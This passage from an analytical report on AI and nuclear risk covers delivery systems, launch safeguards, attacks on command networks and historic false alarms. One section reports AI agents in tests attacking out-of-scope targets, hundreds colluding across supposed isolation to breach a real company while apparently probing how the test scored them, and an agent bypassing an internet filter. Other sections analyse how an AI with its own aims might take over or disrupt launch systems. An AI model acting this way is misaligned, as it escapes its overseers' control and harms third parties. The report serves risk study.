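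The highest figure, 1.44 undetected attempts in a decade, comes mostly from a political assumption that there will be up to four times as many attempts when hiding becomes easy. The basic version assumes one attempt every 20 years and at least a 10% chance of detection, so its result cannot exceed 0.45, and the fastest AI growth brings it to 0.40. Allison and Herzog say they chose values such as the fourfold limit for plausibility, because no precedent exists.

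The starting point may be too optimistic. With a 30-point lead, their formula gives inspectors a more than 99.99% chance of finding a secret programme. They partly justify the rate of attempts by counting programmes that outsiders have discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. The model also counts attempts, not weapons, so an undetected attempt could end in failure, a handful of bombs or an arsenal.

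Finding a programme also helps only if governments can then stop it, as they failed to do in North Korea.

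## Delivering the weapons: missiles, submarines and aircraft

A state that has built a warhead still has to explode it over a target that may be thousands of kilometres away. It needs a missile or aircraft with enough range, a warhead light and sturdy enough for it to carry, and crews who can maintain and fire the weapon. The warhead must be already loaded or near enough to load in time. The launcher must survive until it fires, and the missile or aircraft must then navigate to the target and get past its defences.

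Even long-established nuclear powers have trouble testing and protecting their delivery systems. The United Kingdom has not completed a successful test launch of its Trident submarine missile in more than ten years, according to Kristensen and Korda. Russia had about 67 long-range bombers before Ukrainian drones attacked them at their bases in 2025, and about 60 afterwards.

Five states can put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target to overwhelm missile defences. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia's old Voevoda missile carries up to ten warheads and has four more places for decoys.

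### Launchers and readiness in the nine states

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. It leaves out Russia's short-range launchers and the American fighter aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs.

| State | Aircraft | Land-based launchers | Submarine missiles | Longest missile range | Deployed warheads | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 60 | 324 | 208 | 15,000 km | 1,796 | Silo and submarine missiles ready within minutes |
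| United States | 65 | 400 | 280 | 13,000 km | 1,770 | Many missiles on high alert; bomber weapons in storage at bases |
| China | 20 | 775 | 72 | 13,000 km | 34 | Most warheads in separate storage |
| France | 50 | 0 | 64 | over 9,000 km | 280 | Some submarine missiles on high alert |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 64 | over 10,000 km | 120 | One armed submarine always at sea |
| India | 48 | 88 | 16 | over 5,000 km | 12 | Nearly all warheads in separate storage |
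| Pakistan | 36 | 126 | 0 | 2,000 km | 0 | All warheads in separate storage |
| Israel | 50 | 50 | 20 | 4,000 km | 0 | All warheads probably in separate storage |
| North Korea | none listed | over 150 | 0 | intercontinental | 0 | Unknown |

Some of these figures overstate what a state could fire. France and the United Kingdom each have 64 missile tubes on four submarines, but one submarine is always in overhaul, so each country has only 48 missiles in service. China's total includes 300 launchers for the DF-26, a medium-to-long-range missile, but only about a third of those have a nuclear role.

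The Federation of American Scientists publishes almost the same warhead numbers, but Kristensen and Korda lead that count too, so it does not independently confirm these. They are more confident in their estimates for the United States, the United Kingdom and France than for Russia, and least confident in those for the other five nuclear-armed states.

Russia also stores about 1,794 warheads for short-range weapons, or two-fifths of its stockpile. In December 2024 President Putin called for keeping these short-range forces "on constant alert", but Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that the launchers normally carry nuclear warheads.

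China is moving towards being able to use its nuclear weapons faster. The US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, though no public evidence shows that these missiles carry nuclear warheads. The department also believes that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. China's submarines now patrol almost continuously, perhaps with nuclear weapons aboard. Kristensen and colleagues warn that the American military tends to favour worst-case estimates.

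High readiness is hard on crews. In the 1970s, British missile submarine patrols lasted 60 to 70 days. Repairs to other boats have fallen behind, and patrols now last 150 to 200 days. The longer patrols may have contributed to accidents and operating errors.

### How many warheads they could launch

The 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert are about half of the 4,400 that explode over cities in the worst famine scenario. A sudden launch of all the warheads on alert would roughly match the National Academies' large-war scenario, but could not on its own produce the worst famine scenario.

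The United States and Russia could get closer to 4,400 with time to prepare. They have assigned about 6,100 warheads to long-range missiles and bombers, of which about 3,470 are deployed and the rest are in reserve. To reach 4,400, they would have to load much of the reserve, and 72% of the 6,100 would have to reach cities and explode. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but that adding warheads to all its submarines could take months and changing the load on every land-based missile could take several years.

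The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each under its counting rules. It expired in February 2026, so both countries are now free to deploy more. Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, but the US government turned down a Russian offer to extend them.

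China cannot deliver anywhere near 4,400 weapons. It has assigned about 480 warheads to missiles with intercontinental range, close to the 500 weapons used in the largest modelled India–Pakistan war, which leaves 2.5 billion people without food. China has more launchers than warheads, so every new warhead could soon have a missile to carry it. The US Defense Department predicted in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, though Kristensen and colleagues note that this depends on many uncertain factors.

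Each of the other six states has fewer than 300 warheads in its stockpile. Pakistan's missiles and most of India's cannot reach beyond their own region.

Killing ten million people takes far fewer launchers. The British submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads of up to 100 kilotons each, and an American one carries about 80 on average. If all its warheads exploded over crowded cities, either submarine could probably kill more than ten million people.

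### How long newcomers take

North Korea, the newest nuclear state, first showed a short-range Scud missile in 1984 and a medium-range missile in 1993. The Hwasong-15, the oldest intercontinental missile that Kristensen and Korda list as operational, appeared in 2017. That was 33 years after the Scud and 11 years after the country's first nuclear test.

Later models came faster, in 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Yet Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that North Korea has produced a working nuclear warhead for any of them, though it could have one that outsiders have not seen. In 2024 North Korea also claimed to have tested part of a system for carrying several warheads on one missile, but South Korean officials said the test had failed.

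India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and fielded a missile with a range of more than 5,000 km in 2023. It was in less of a hurry, partly because Pakistan, one of its main rivals, is next door. A country that already launches satellites could probably move faster than either, since space rockets and long-range missiles share much technology.

Even countries experienced in building missiles can face long delays. Russia planned to introduce its Sarmat missile in 2018. The missile had a successful flight test in April 2022 but no other known success until May 2026, and one failure badly damaged the test silo. The replacement for America's land-based missiles is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate.

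A newcomer to nuclear weapons does not need intercontinental missiles to kill ten million people if there are crowded cities nearby. North Korea has more than 100 launchers for the medium-range missile it showed in 1993. Aircraft would also be enough for some targets, if they could get past air defences.

### Weapons that travel without a crew

Russia is developing two nuclear-powered weapons that would travel for many hours or even days with nobody aboard. Poseidon is an underwater drone with a claimed range of up to 10,000 km. Burevestnik is a cruise missile, which flies through the atmosphere under power all the way to its target.

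Russia claims to have tested its Poseidon drone in October 2025. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that the Khabarovsk, the submarine that will carry Poseidon, began sea trials in August 2026. The submarine can carry up to six of the drones and must pass further trials before the navy accepts it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. Estimates of Poseidon's yield run from 2 to 100 megatons, and Centrum.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* notes that nobody has confirmed any of them.

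Burevestnik has had nearly a dozen failed tests. One missile sank at sea, and seven people died in an attempt to recover it. Russia says that in October 2025 another flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda think Burevestnik is still several years from deployment.

Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, treats both weapons as part of a series of theatrical displays that exposed a gap between Russian propaganda and real capabilities. Burevestnik's record up to 2025 supports this view, but if the October flight went as Russia says, the missile has some real capability.

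People can still control the use of a weapon that has no crew aboard, as they do with ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. The Khabarovsk has a crew of about 100, according to Centrum.cz, so people would presumably still have to receive and carry out an order before a Poseidon left the submarine.

The Poseidon torpedo would travel on its own for much longer than a missile. A missile from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, while Poseidon would take 54 hours to cover 10,000 km at its highest claimed speed of 185 km/h. A government might change its mind in that time, but radio waves barely penetrate deep water, so an order to stop might never arrive.

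Human control would weaken much further if Russia left Poseidons waiting at sea by themselves. Software would then have to decide whether a signal was a genuine order to attack, with no crew to question it. There is no public evidence that Russia plans to do this.

Poseidon would add little to the number of weapons Russia can deliver. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* reports plans for 30 of the drones and four submarines. It cites the analyst William Alberque, who sees Poseidon as primarily a weapon of retaliation. The article also says experts disagree about whether the drone's noise at high speed would reveal it.

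### What AI could add

Long-range delivery does not depend on modern AI. Some of the American land-based missiles in service today date from 1979 and can reach targets 13,000 km away.

AI could help more with weapons that spend hours near the ground or under water, where they have to avoid obstacles and defences. It could also help military staff plan routes, assign warheads to targets and revise the plan after losing some launchers. Better predictions of when parts will fail could keep more missiles and submarines ready. A country new to building missiles could use AI to analyse test flights and correct faults sooner. The country would still have to fly the missiles to learn whether they worked, and other governments would see many of those flights.

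AI could change bombers more, because a bomber crew stays with its weapons until it releases them and can turn back before then. If AI flew the aircraft, a launch would no longer depend on the crew's willingness to carry it out. Kristensen and Korda list no uncrewed nuclear bombers in any of the nine arsenals.

AI helps much less with production, fuel and basing. Russia has loaded only about two new missiles a year into the silos at Kozelsk, one of its missile fields. Slow construction has left whole brigades of mobile launchers parked on temporary concrete. The submarine Khabarovsk began its first sea trials about 12 years after construction started. Kristensen and Korda attribute Russia's delays to sanctions, poor industrial performance and the demands of the war in Ukraine. Software could improve industrial performance somewhat. Robots that could build shipyards and rocket factories would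 help far more, as they would with fissile material.

### How delivery limits the four routes

Developing delivery systems adds years to the time a new nuclear state needs to obtain fissile material, though it can do some of the work on both at once. Delivering forty weapons would require dozens of reliable missiles or aircraft. A terrorist group might try to smuggle one bomb into a city, but smuggling in forty undetected is much less plausible. No newcomer could deliver thousands of weapons unless industry changed completely.

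An intruder who sent a false launch order could fire only weapons already on launchers. Pakistan and Israel probably have none, and India and China very few. Troops in those countries would first have to fetch warheads from storage, which would give them and their commanders time to question the order. The United States and Russia each have roughly a thousand warheads on high alert, so a successful intrusion in either country could kill tens of millions of people even before the other side retaliated.

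Delivery requirements limit an attack least when misled leaders order it themselves. These leaders can use every weapon that is already loaded, and in a crisis lasting several days they can also arm bombers. The weapons can add to the confusion too, because China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and a country under attack may be unable to tell which kind is coming.

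If a state let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, the system could quickly launch only those that were ready to fire. Many American and Russian missiles already are, and more Chinese ones may be in the future. Where warheads stay in storage, soldiers would still have to load them before any launch.

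## Whether an attacker could take over a launch system

To fire weapons already on launchers, an intruder would have to get crews or machines to act on an order that nobody with launch authority had given. The United States has published more than any other nuclear-armed state about how it guards against this, though it keeps the most important details secret.

### How a launch order travels

Official American documents reveal enough to divide a launch into six steps, each with its own safeguards.

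| Step | What happens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missile | Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics; voice calls to the sensor sites |
| Consultation | The President confers with the Secretary of Defense and commanders | Dedicated links and several command posts, some of them in aircraft |
| Decision | The President picks an option or waits | Only the President may order a launch |
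| Authentication | The President proves who he is | Codes unique to him |
| Transmission | Command centres send a coded order to the forces | Encryption and several separate channels |
| Execution | Crews check the order and carry it out | Two-person rule, locks on weapons, screening of staff |

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* explains that staff at the warning step combine sensor data with intelligence and look for two independent sources on the same event, such as radar and infrared satellites. An intruder who put false missiles on a radar screen would also have to make the satellites show matching launches.

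After the President has decided, command centres send his order to the forces as an emergency action message. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes channels ranging from simple phone lines to highly classified systems. If an attack destroyed the command posts on the ground, aircraft could relay the message or launch the silo-based missiles themselves. The Department of Defense distinguishes the everyday network from the "thin-line", a tougher set of links that should keep the President connected to his forces through a nuclear war. Someone who broke into the everyday network would not necessarily get into the thin-line.

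Crews check that a message is authentic before they act on it. Under the two-person rule, nobody can complete a critical action alone. Permissive action links are locks that need a code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says such measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and delaying an intruder helps if guards arrive in time.

Having people at the end of the chain gives less protection than it may seem to, because they rely on authentication codes to tell whether an order is genuine. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, measures how reliably crews receive a valid message and "perform all necessary actions", according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). Crews therefore train to act on valid orders quickly. They would probably reject a message with the wrong codes, but they have little reason to refuse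 one with the right codes, especially in a crisis when they already expect an order.

The President's codes have gone missing more than once. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and that the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981. Losing the codes is more likely to stop a real order than to allow a false one, because whoever found them would still have to convince officers that they were the President. AI-generated voices make this impersonation easier, but the caller would also need access to the President's secure lines.

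### "Always" and "never"

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the tension between these two goals of nuclear control the "always/never" dilemma (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019). "Positive" controls serve the first goal and "negative" controls serve the second.

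A small example shows how they conflict. The numbers are invented. Suppose the President can send an order over four separate channels during an attack, and each has a 70% chance of working. Suppose also that an intruder has a 1% chance of being able to forge an order on any given channel, and that the channels succeed or fail independently. If crews act on an order from a single channel, then:

chance that a genuine order fails = 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

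chance that a forgery gets through = 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

Extra channels make a genuine order more likely to get through, but they also give an intruder more to attack. Commanders could instead tell crews to wait until the same order arrives on two channels.

| Rule for crews | Genuine order fails | Forged order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one channel | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Wait for a second channel | 8.4% | 0.06% |

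The stricter rule cuts the chance of a forgery by a factor of more than 60, but genuine orders fail ten times as often. That protection depends on the channels having separate weaknesses. If a single flaw gave access to all four, an intruder with a 1% chance of finding it would have a 1% chance of success under either rule.

Strategic Command measures how reliably crews carry out valid orders. There appears to be no public equivalent for how reliably the system prevents unauthorized launches, partly because nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authority, so there is no failure rate to measure.

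Nuclear-armed states balance the two goals differently. Storing warheads apart from launchers, as Pakistan and probably Israel do, gives protection that does not depend on software, but it slows the response and an enemy might destroy the storage sites first. Russia's system seems to require two officials to agree. This guards against one reckless leader but is less effective against a forged order, because crews see only the order that reaches them.

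A British submarine has to be able to retaliate even if an attack has destroyed the government. Each Prime Minister therefore writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do in that case, and British missiles reportedly need no code from ashore to launch. An outside intruder has less to steal or forge under this system, but security depends more on the crew's discipline.

Some states may let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that this makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed an established red line. Delegating this authority would also help an intruder, who would have more people to deceive and fewer checks to get past.

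Outsiders know very little about several of these systems. Wellerstein could not establish in 2019 who may order a launch in North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces, but outsiders do not know whether or how he has delegated that authority. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia Pacific*, arms control agreements leave out nuclear command systems because they are too opaque for anyone to verify compliance. An attacker would need to find only one weak system among the nine nuclear-armed states, and evidence from the United States cannot show how weak the weakest system is.

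### Failures and warnings

In October 2010, launch crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit board. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (The New York Times, 2017) that the crews could not have fired the missiles or known if someone else was trying to. According to Blair, a later investigation found that hackers could have disabled such missiles by shutting down their guidance systems. Both the accident and the flaw threatened the "always" half of the dilemma, but neither would have let an outsider launch a missile.

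In a more worrying case, Blair wrote that the Pentagon discovered in the 1990s that hackers might have been able to take control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sent launch orders to submarines. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order unless a second source confirmed it. Blair learned of this from interviews with military officials, so outsiders cannot check the details. If he was right, part of the forgery route was once open, and the Navy closed it with the same kind of rule as in the invented example.

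The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that the United States could not be confident its critical military computer systems would work under attack by a skilled and well-funded opponent. Test teams regularly defeated military systems using tools from the internet. The board also found that nobody had tested most of the nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers.

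Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons then in development, according to *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. The report did not name the systems, so this does not show that anyone could do the same to a nuclear launch system. Testers also start with permission and often with access that an outsider would first have to gain. But the military whose engineers and contractors built those weapons is now replacing its nuclear command network.

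Congress has responded by requiring the Pentagon to assess every year how well nuclear command would withstand a cyberattack, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the defence act for 2022, it also ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, the command network and the warning system, partly to prevent "cyber-related and other risks" that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use. Such "fail-safe" reviews look for ways a weapon could go off by accident, by mistake or without permission. The Congressional Research Service describes this review's mandate but none of its findings.

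The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, such as that engineers can test a technology adequately and that it will then mostly behave as designed. It adds that frontier model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise to judge whether an AI agent could get into a launch system.

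### What modernisation changes

The age of the American nuclear command and control system has helped protect it. Harvey (2019) notes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that parts of the system date from the 1960s. Cortino and Murphy report that the equipment last had a major upgrade in the 1980s and that people often call the system a "patchwork". The Department of Defense says the old systems had little exposure to cyberattack because they were isolated from the internet.

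Old equipment, however, breaks and becomes hard to repair. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising the network would cost $154 billion over ten years. The new systems have to run on "internet-like networks", and the Department of Defense expects cyber risks to "accelerate" as they move to internet protocols. These protocols can run on private networks with no link to the public internet, so using them does not by itself give outsiders a way in. But far more people know how to attack internet protocols than know how to attack a unique system from the 1960s, and AI models have far more material about them to learn from.

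Modern equipment can also be safer, because designers can build in encryption and monitoring from the start. The Department of Defense says the new nuclear forces will meet modern cyber standards, and Cortino and Murphy want that protection to extend to the computer chips. Whether the new network will be more secure than the old one depends on design choices that are mostly secret and in some cases not yet made.

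The number of systems makes those choices harder to check. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that a very large number of other military networks feed into the nuclear ones or could. Each connection is a possible way in, but most lead to data that help people understand a situation rather than to weapon controls.

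Combining data can also remove a safeguard, because separate displays might reveal an error by contradicting each other. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for the command that defends North American airspace. Before Pathfinder, the data stayed in separate systems and staff could not see it all together. They can now assess threats faster, but if they come to rely on one merged display, an error in the merging software could affect everything they see.

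Using commercial technology in a launch system could give attackers a way in through its suppliers. Shaw and colleagues cite the explosive pagers that killed and injured members of Hezbollah in 2024 as an example of what an attacker can do by deeply infiltrating a commercial supply chain. A military network with no internet connection still needs software, chips and repairs from outside. Inspectors can check these deliveries, but isolating the network is not enough alone to make them safe.

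The people who run nuclear forces are also easier to find than they used to be. Phones, apps and data brokers reveal where they live and what worries them. Shaw and colleagues warn that attackers could use AI to identify many of them and deceive, distract or blackmail each one with tailored messages. The military screens its nuclear staff for poor judgement and divided loyalties, but Shaw and colleagues argue that this screening fails to account for an enemy's ability to influence a person's weaknesses. The two-person rule helps because an attacker would have to win over two people at the same post, though it helps less if the attacker only wants to distract them.

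### What AI agents can already break into

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Nuclear launch systems are among the most hardened targets. The rating means that OpenAI no longer assumes strong defences would stop the model, but it does not mean that anyone has tried the model on a launch system.

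The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also measured rapid progress. It runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to get through several computers in turn. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. It did this without being asked, by tampering with software the targets relied on. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, and all the attacks were simulated.

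AI agents have also got into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

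Anthropic disclosed similar cases that month. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI reported that one of its agents had bypassed an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

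These cases show that AI agents can break into working organisations without being told to, that hundreds of agents can work together on an attack, and that isolation can fail when it depends on people configuring software correctly. These findings matter for nuclear command because a network that its operators meant to isolate may not be isolated.

### Why a launch system is harder to take over

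The systems that AI agents entered in 2026 differed from a launch system in three ways. They were connected to the internet, so the agents could reach them directly. No crew had to turn a key before the attack took effect. The systems also ran largely on ordinary commercial software that appears throughout a model's training data, so the agents could learn how they worked.

If a part of the launch system has no outside connection, an AI cannot reach it just by being better at hacking. It needs a person, a delivery or a radio signal to get across the gap. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) describes a workshop whose participants proposed such gaps to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems. Outsiders do not know how many parts of the American network are cut off like this, or how many will be after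 modernisation.

An agent improves its chances by trying an attack many times and learning from the failures, but only a few governments and contractors have a launch system to practise on. Attempts on a real system could also raise the alarm.

Another invented example shows how much the alarm matters. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. An agent that could make 200 attempts unnoticed would succeed at least once with a probability of 87%. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the intruder out for good:

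P(success) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

In the second case, the number of attempts an agent can make hardly matters, because the defenders will usually catch it first. AI would make a much bigger difference by making each attempt harder to detect or more likely to work. This is also why good monitoring may protect a launch system better than another lock.

Well-designed codes are hard to guess even with stronger AI. An attacker would more plausibly look for mistakes in how people made, stored or used the codes, and AI agents are good at finding mistakes in software. An insider could be even more useful. A government with spies inside a rival's military, access to its suppliers and a model like Astra is therefore a much more serious threat than a lone hacker with the same model. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues said China and Russia can create weaknesses in an opponent's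 networks as well as exploit existing ones.

Such governments have little reason to cause a launch, however. American missiles presumably have targets mainly in Russia, China and North Korea, so a government there that hijacked them could cause an attack on its own country. It would gain much more by disabling the missiles. The risk of being hit would not deter a terrorist group that wanted mass death, and it might not deter an AI with aims of its own, but both would find it much harder than a government would to recruit insiders or tamper with military suppliers. An AI could overcome some of this disadvantage if it got into a state's own cyber forces, or if people gave it a role inside the launch system.

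An attacker would also have to hijack a large number of missiles to cause mass deaths directly. Many American silo-based missiles carry a single warhead, so one hijacked missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city but probably not ten million. The greater danger is that the target country would retaliate, because it could not easily tell a hijacked missile from a deliberate attack. The government that had lost control of the missile would have perhaps half an hour to convince the target country that the launch was unauthorized.

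Public evidence suggests that an outsider using AI is currently unlikely to take control of a launch in the United States. The attacker would have to break into an isolated network, produce an order that passes authentication and avoid detection. No known intrusion, by people or AI, has come close to doing all three. This judgement deserves moderate confidence at best, because official testers have repeatedly found weaknesses that the builders of military systems had missed, and AI's hacking ability is improving within months while the nuclear network changes over decades. Outsiders also have almost no evidence about several other nuclear-armed states.

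### Blocking or corrupting communications

Disrupting a launch system is much easier than controlling it. An attacker who jams a satellite link or crashes a computer doesn't need valid codes or cooperation from crews. In the 2010 outage, one badly fitted circuit board was enough to cut off 50 missiles.

Redundancy limits the damage an attacker could do. To stop a genuine American order, they would have to block every channel to every part of the force, including submarines at sea and aircraft. But even an attack that stopped no orders could be dangerous. Officials who lost contact with their satellites or missile bases during a crisis might have only minutes to decide whether the cause was a fault, a spying operation gone wrong or the start of a nuclear attack. They could not easily dismiss the last explanation, because an enemy planning a first strike would have good reason to cut those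 links first. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials have said that an attack on American nuclear command would be highly escalatory.

Corrupted data could be worse than a blackout, because people may not notice it. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor readings, slowing reactions and spreading confusion. They also think AI-assisted cyberattacks could harass parts of the network so that someone else appears to be trying to disable it. A third party that could never launch a missile might bring two nuclear powers closer to war this way. Leaders would still have to misread the situation and choose to use nuclear weapons, which they declined to do after the false warnings of the Cold War.

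An attacker might disrupt nuclear command without meaning to. Harvey notes that parts of the American command system also serve ordinary military operations. In a conventional war, an enemy would have strong reasons to attack the satellites and networks that guide conventional forces, and some of that equipment might also carry nuclear warnings or orders. The victim would see its nuclear command failing and have to guess whether the attacker had intended it. An AI agent told to disable an enemy's military communications could make the same mistake faster, since it might not recognise that a link had a nuclear role or understand why that mattered.

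Governments have few shared understandings about attacks on nuclear command systems, according to the Nautilus Institute. Many agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union banned interference with the satellites and other means that each side used to check compliance, but the institute says they did not cover nuclear command itself. A promise to leave nuclear command systems alone would be hard to verify, but it would still give commanders a reason to keep their hackers and AI agents out of them.

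Fear of disruption can also lead a government to weaken its safeguards against an unauthorised launch. If it expects to lose contact with its forces, it may allow commanders to fire without further orders, or move warheads from storage onto missiles. Both steps make retaliation more certain, but they also remove some of the barriers to an intruder during a crisis, when crews are least likely to question an order.

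## Whether AI could lead human leaders to launch

If a president is misled into ordering a nuclear attack, the order is still genuine, so safeguards against forged orders would not stop it. The codes would be correct, and crews train to obey. Whether a launch happens would then depend mostly on what the president and a few advisers believe and how long they think they can wait.

### Launch on warning

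A government that waits for incoming warheads to land may lose its missiles in silos, because they cannot move out of the way. It could launch them on warning, but it could not call them back if the warning was false. Detecting an attack, assessing it and sending out an order take up much of a Russian missile's 30-minute flight, so the US President might have less than ten minutes to decide.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017. They point out that fast, certain retaliation discourages a surprise attack in calm times but makes a false alarm more dangerous in a crisis. They think Russia has moved towards launching under attack because its leaders doubt their mobile missiles would survive a first strike.

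How much a warning should worry a leader depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

odds of an attack after a warning = odds before it × strength of the evidence

A signal's strength as evidence is how many times more likely it is during a real attack than when there is none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a satellite alarm is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack, and that a blank radar screen a few minutes later is 50 times more likely if there is no attack.

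| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | After the satellite alarm | After radar shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.02% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% | 17% |

A leader could dismiss a warning of a nuclear attack in a calm year but would find the same warning nearly convincing in a crisis, unless a second kind of sensor contradicted it. AI could make leaders more suspicious before the warning arrives, falsify the evidence, or lead them to trust a wrong interpretation of it, but it could also improve the evidence.

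### The best-known false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, wrongly showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The displays showed missiles heading for command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The National Security Archive describes the apparent cause as a routine test of an overworked computer system.

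An AI program that judges whether an object looks like a missile would not have helped in 1979, because the false data showed a realistic attack. It might have made the warning more convincing. A program that compared the display with the raw satellite data could have exposed the error within seconds, though ordinary software could have done that too.

On 3 June 1980, American warning screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. The strange numbers made operators suspicious, and a faulty computer chip had caused them, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents. Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning. Some bomber crews started their engines, but this time no one convened a conference call to assess the threat, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The National Security Archive's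 *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the Secretary of Defense told President Carter to be prepared for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. AI could have traced the fault faster, but people recognized the warning as false without it.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is harder to judge. Three weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he did so because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

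A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors, according to an analysis on armscontrol.ru. The Soviet Union had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out background light. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, Russia Matters reports.

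A program trained on earlier launches would have been trained on few reflections like these, if any, and might have confidently classified them as missiles. The program could have helped if it had also used the radar data, which showed no missiles. Petrov's main argument was about how a nuclear war would begin. A current language model could probably produce the same argument, but a program that only classifies infrared signals could not.

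In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked like it could be a missile from a submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Within minutes the Russians could see that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. AI could have been most useful in this case, since software is good at matching a radar track against a list of announced launches.

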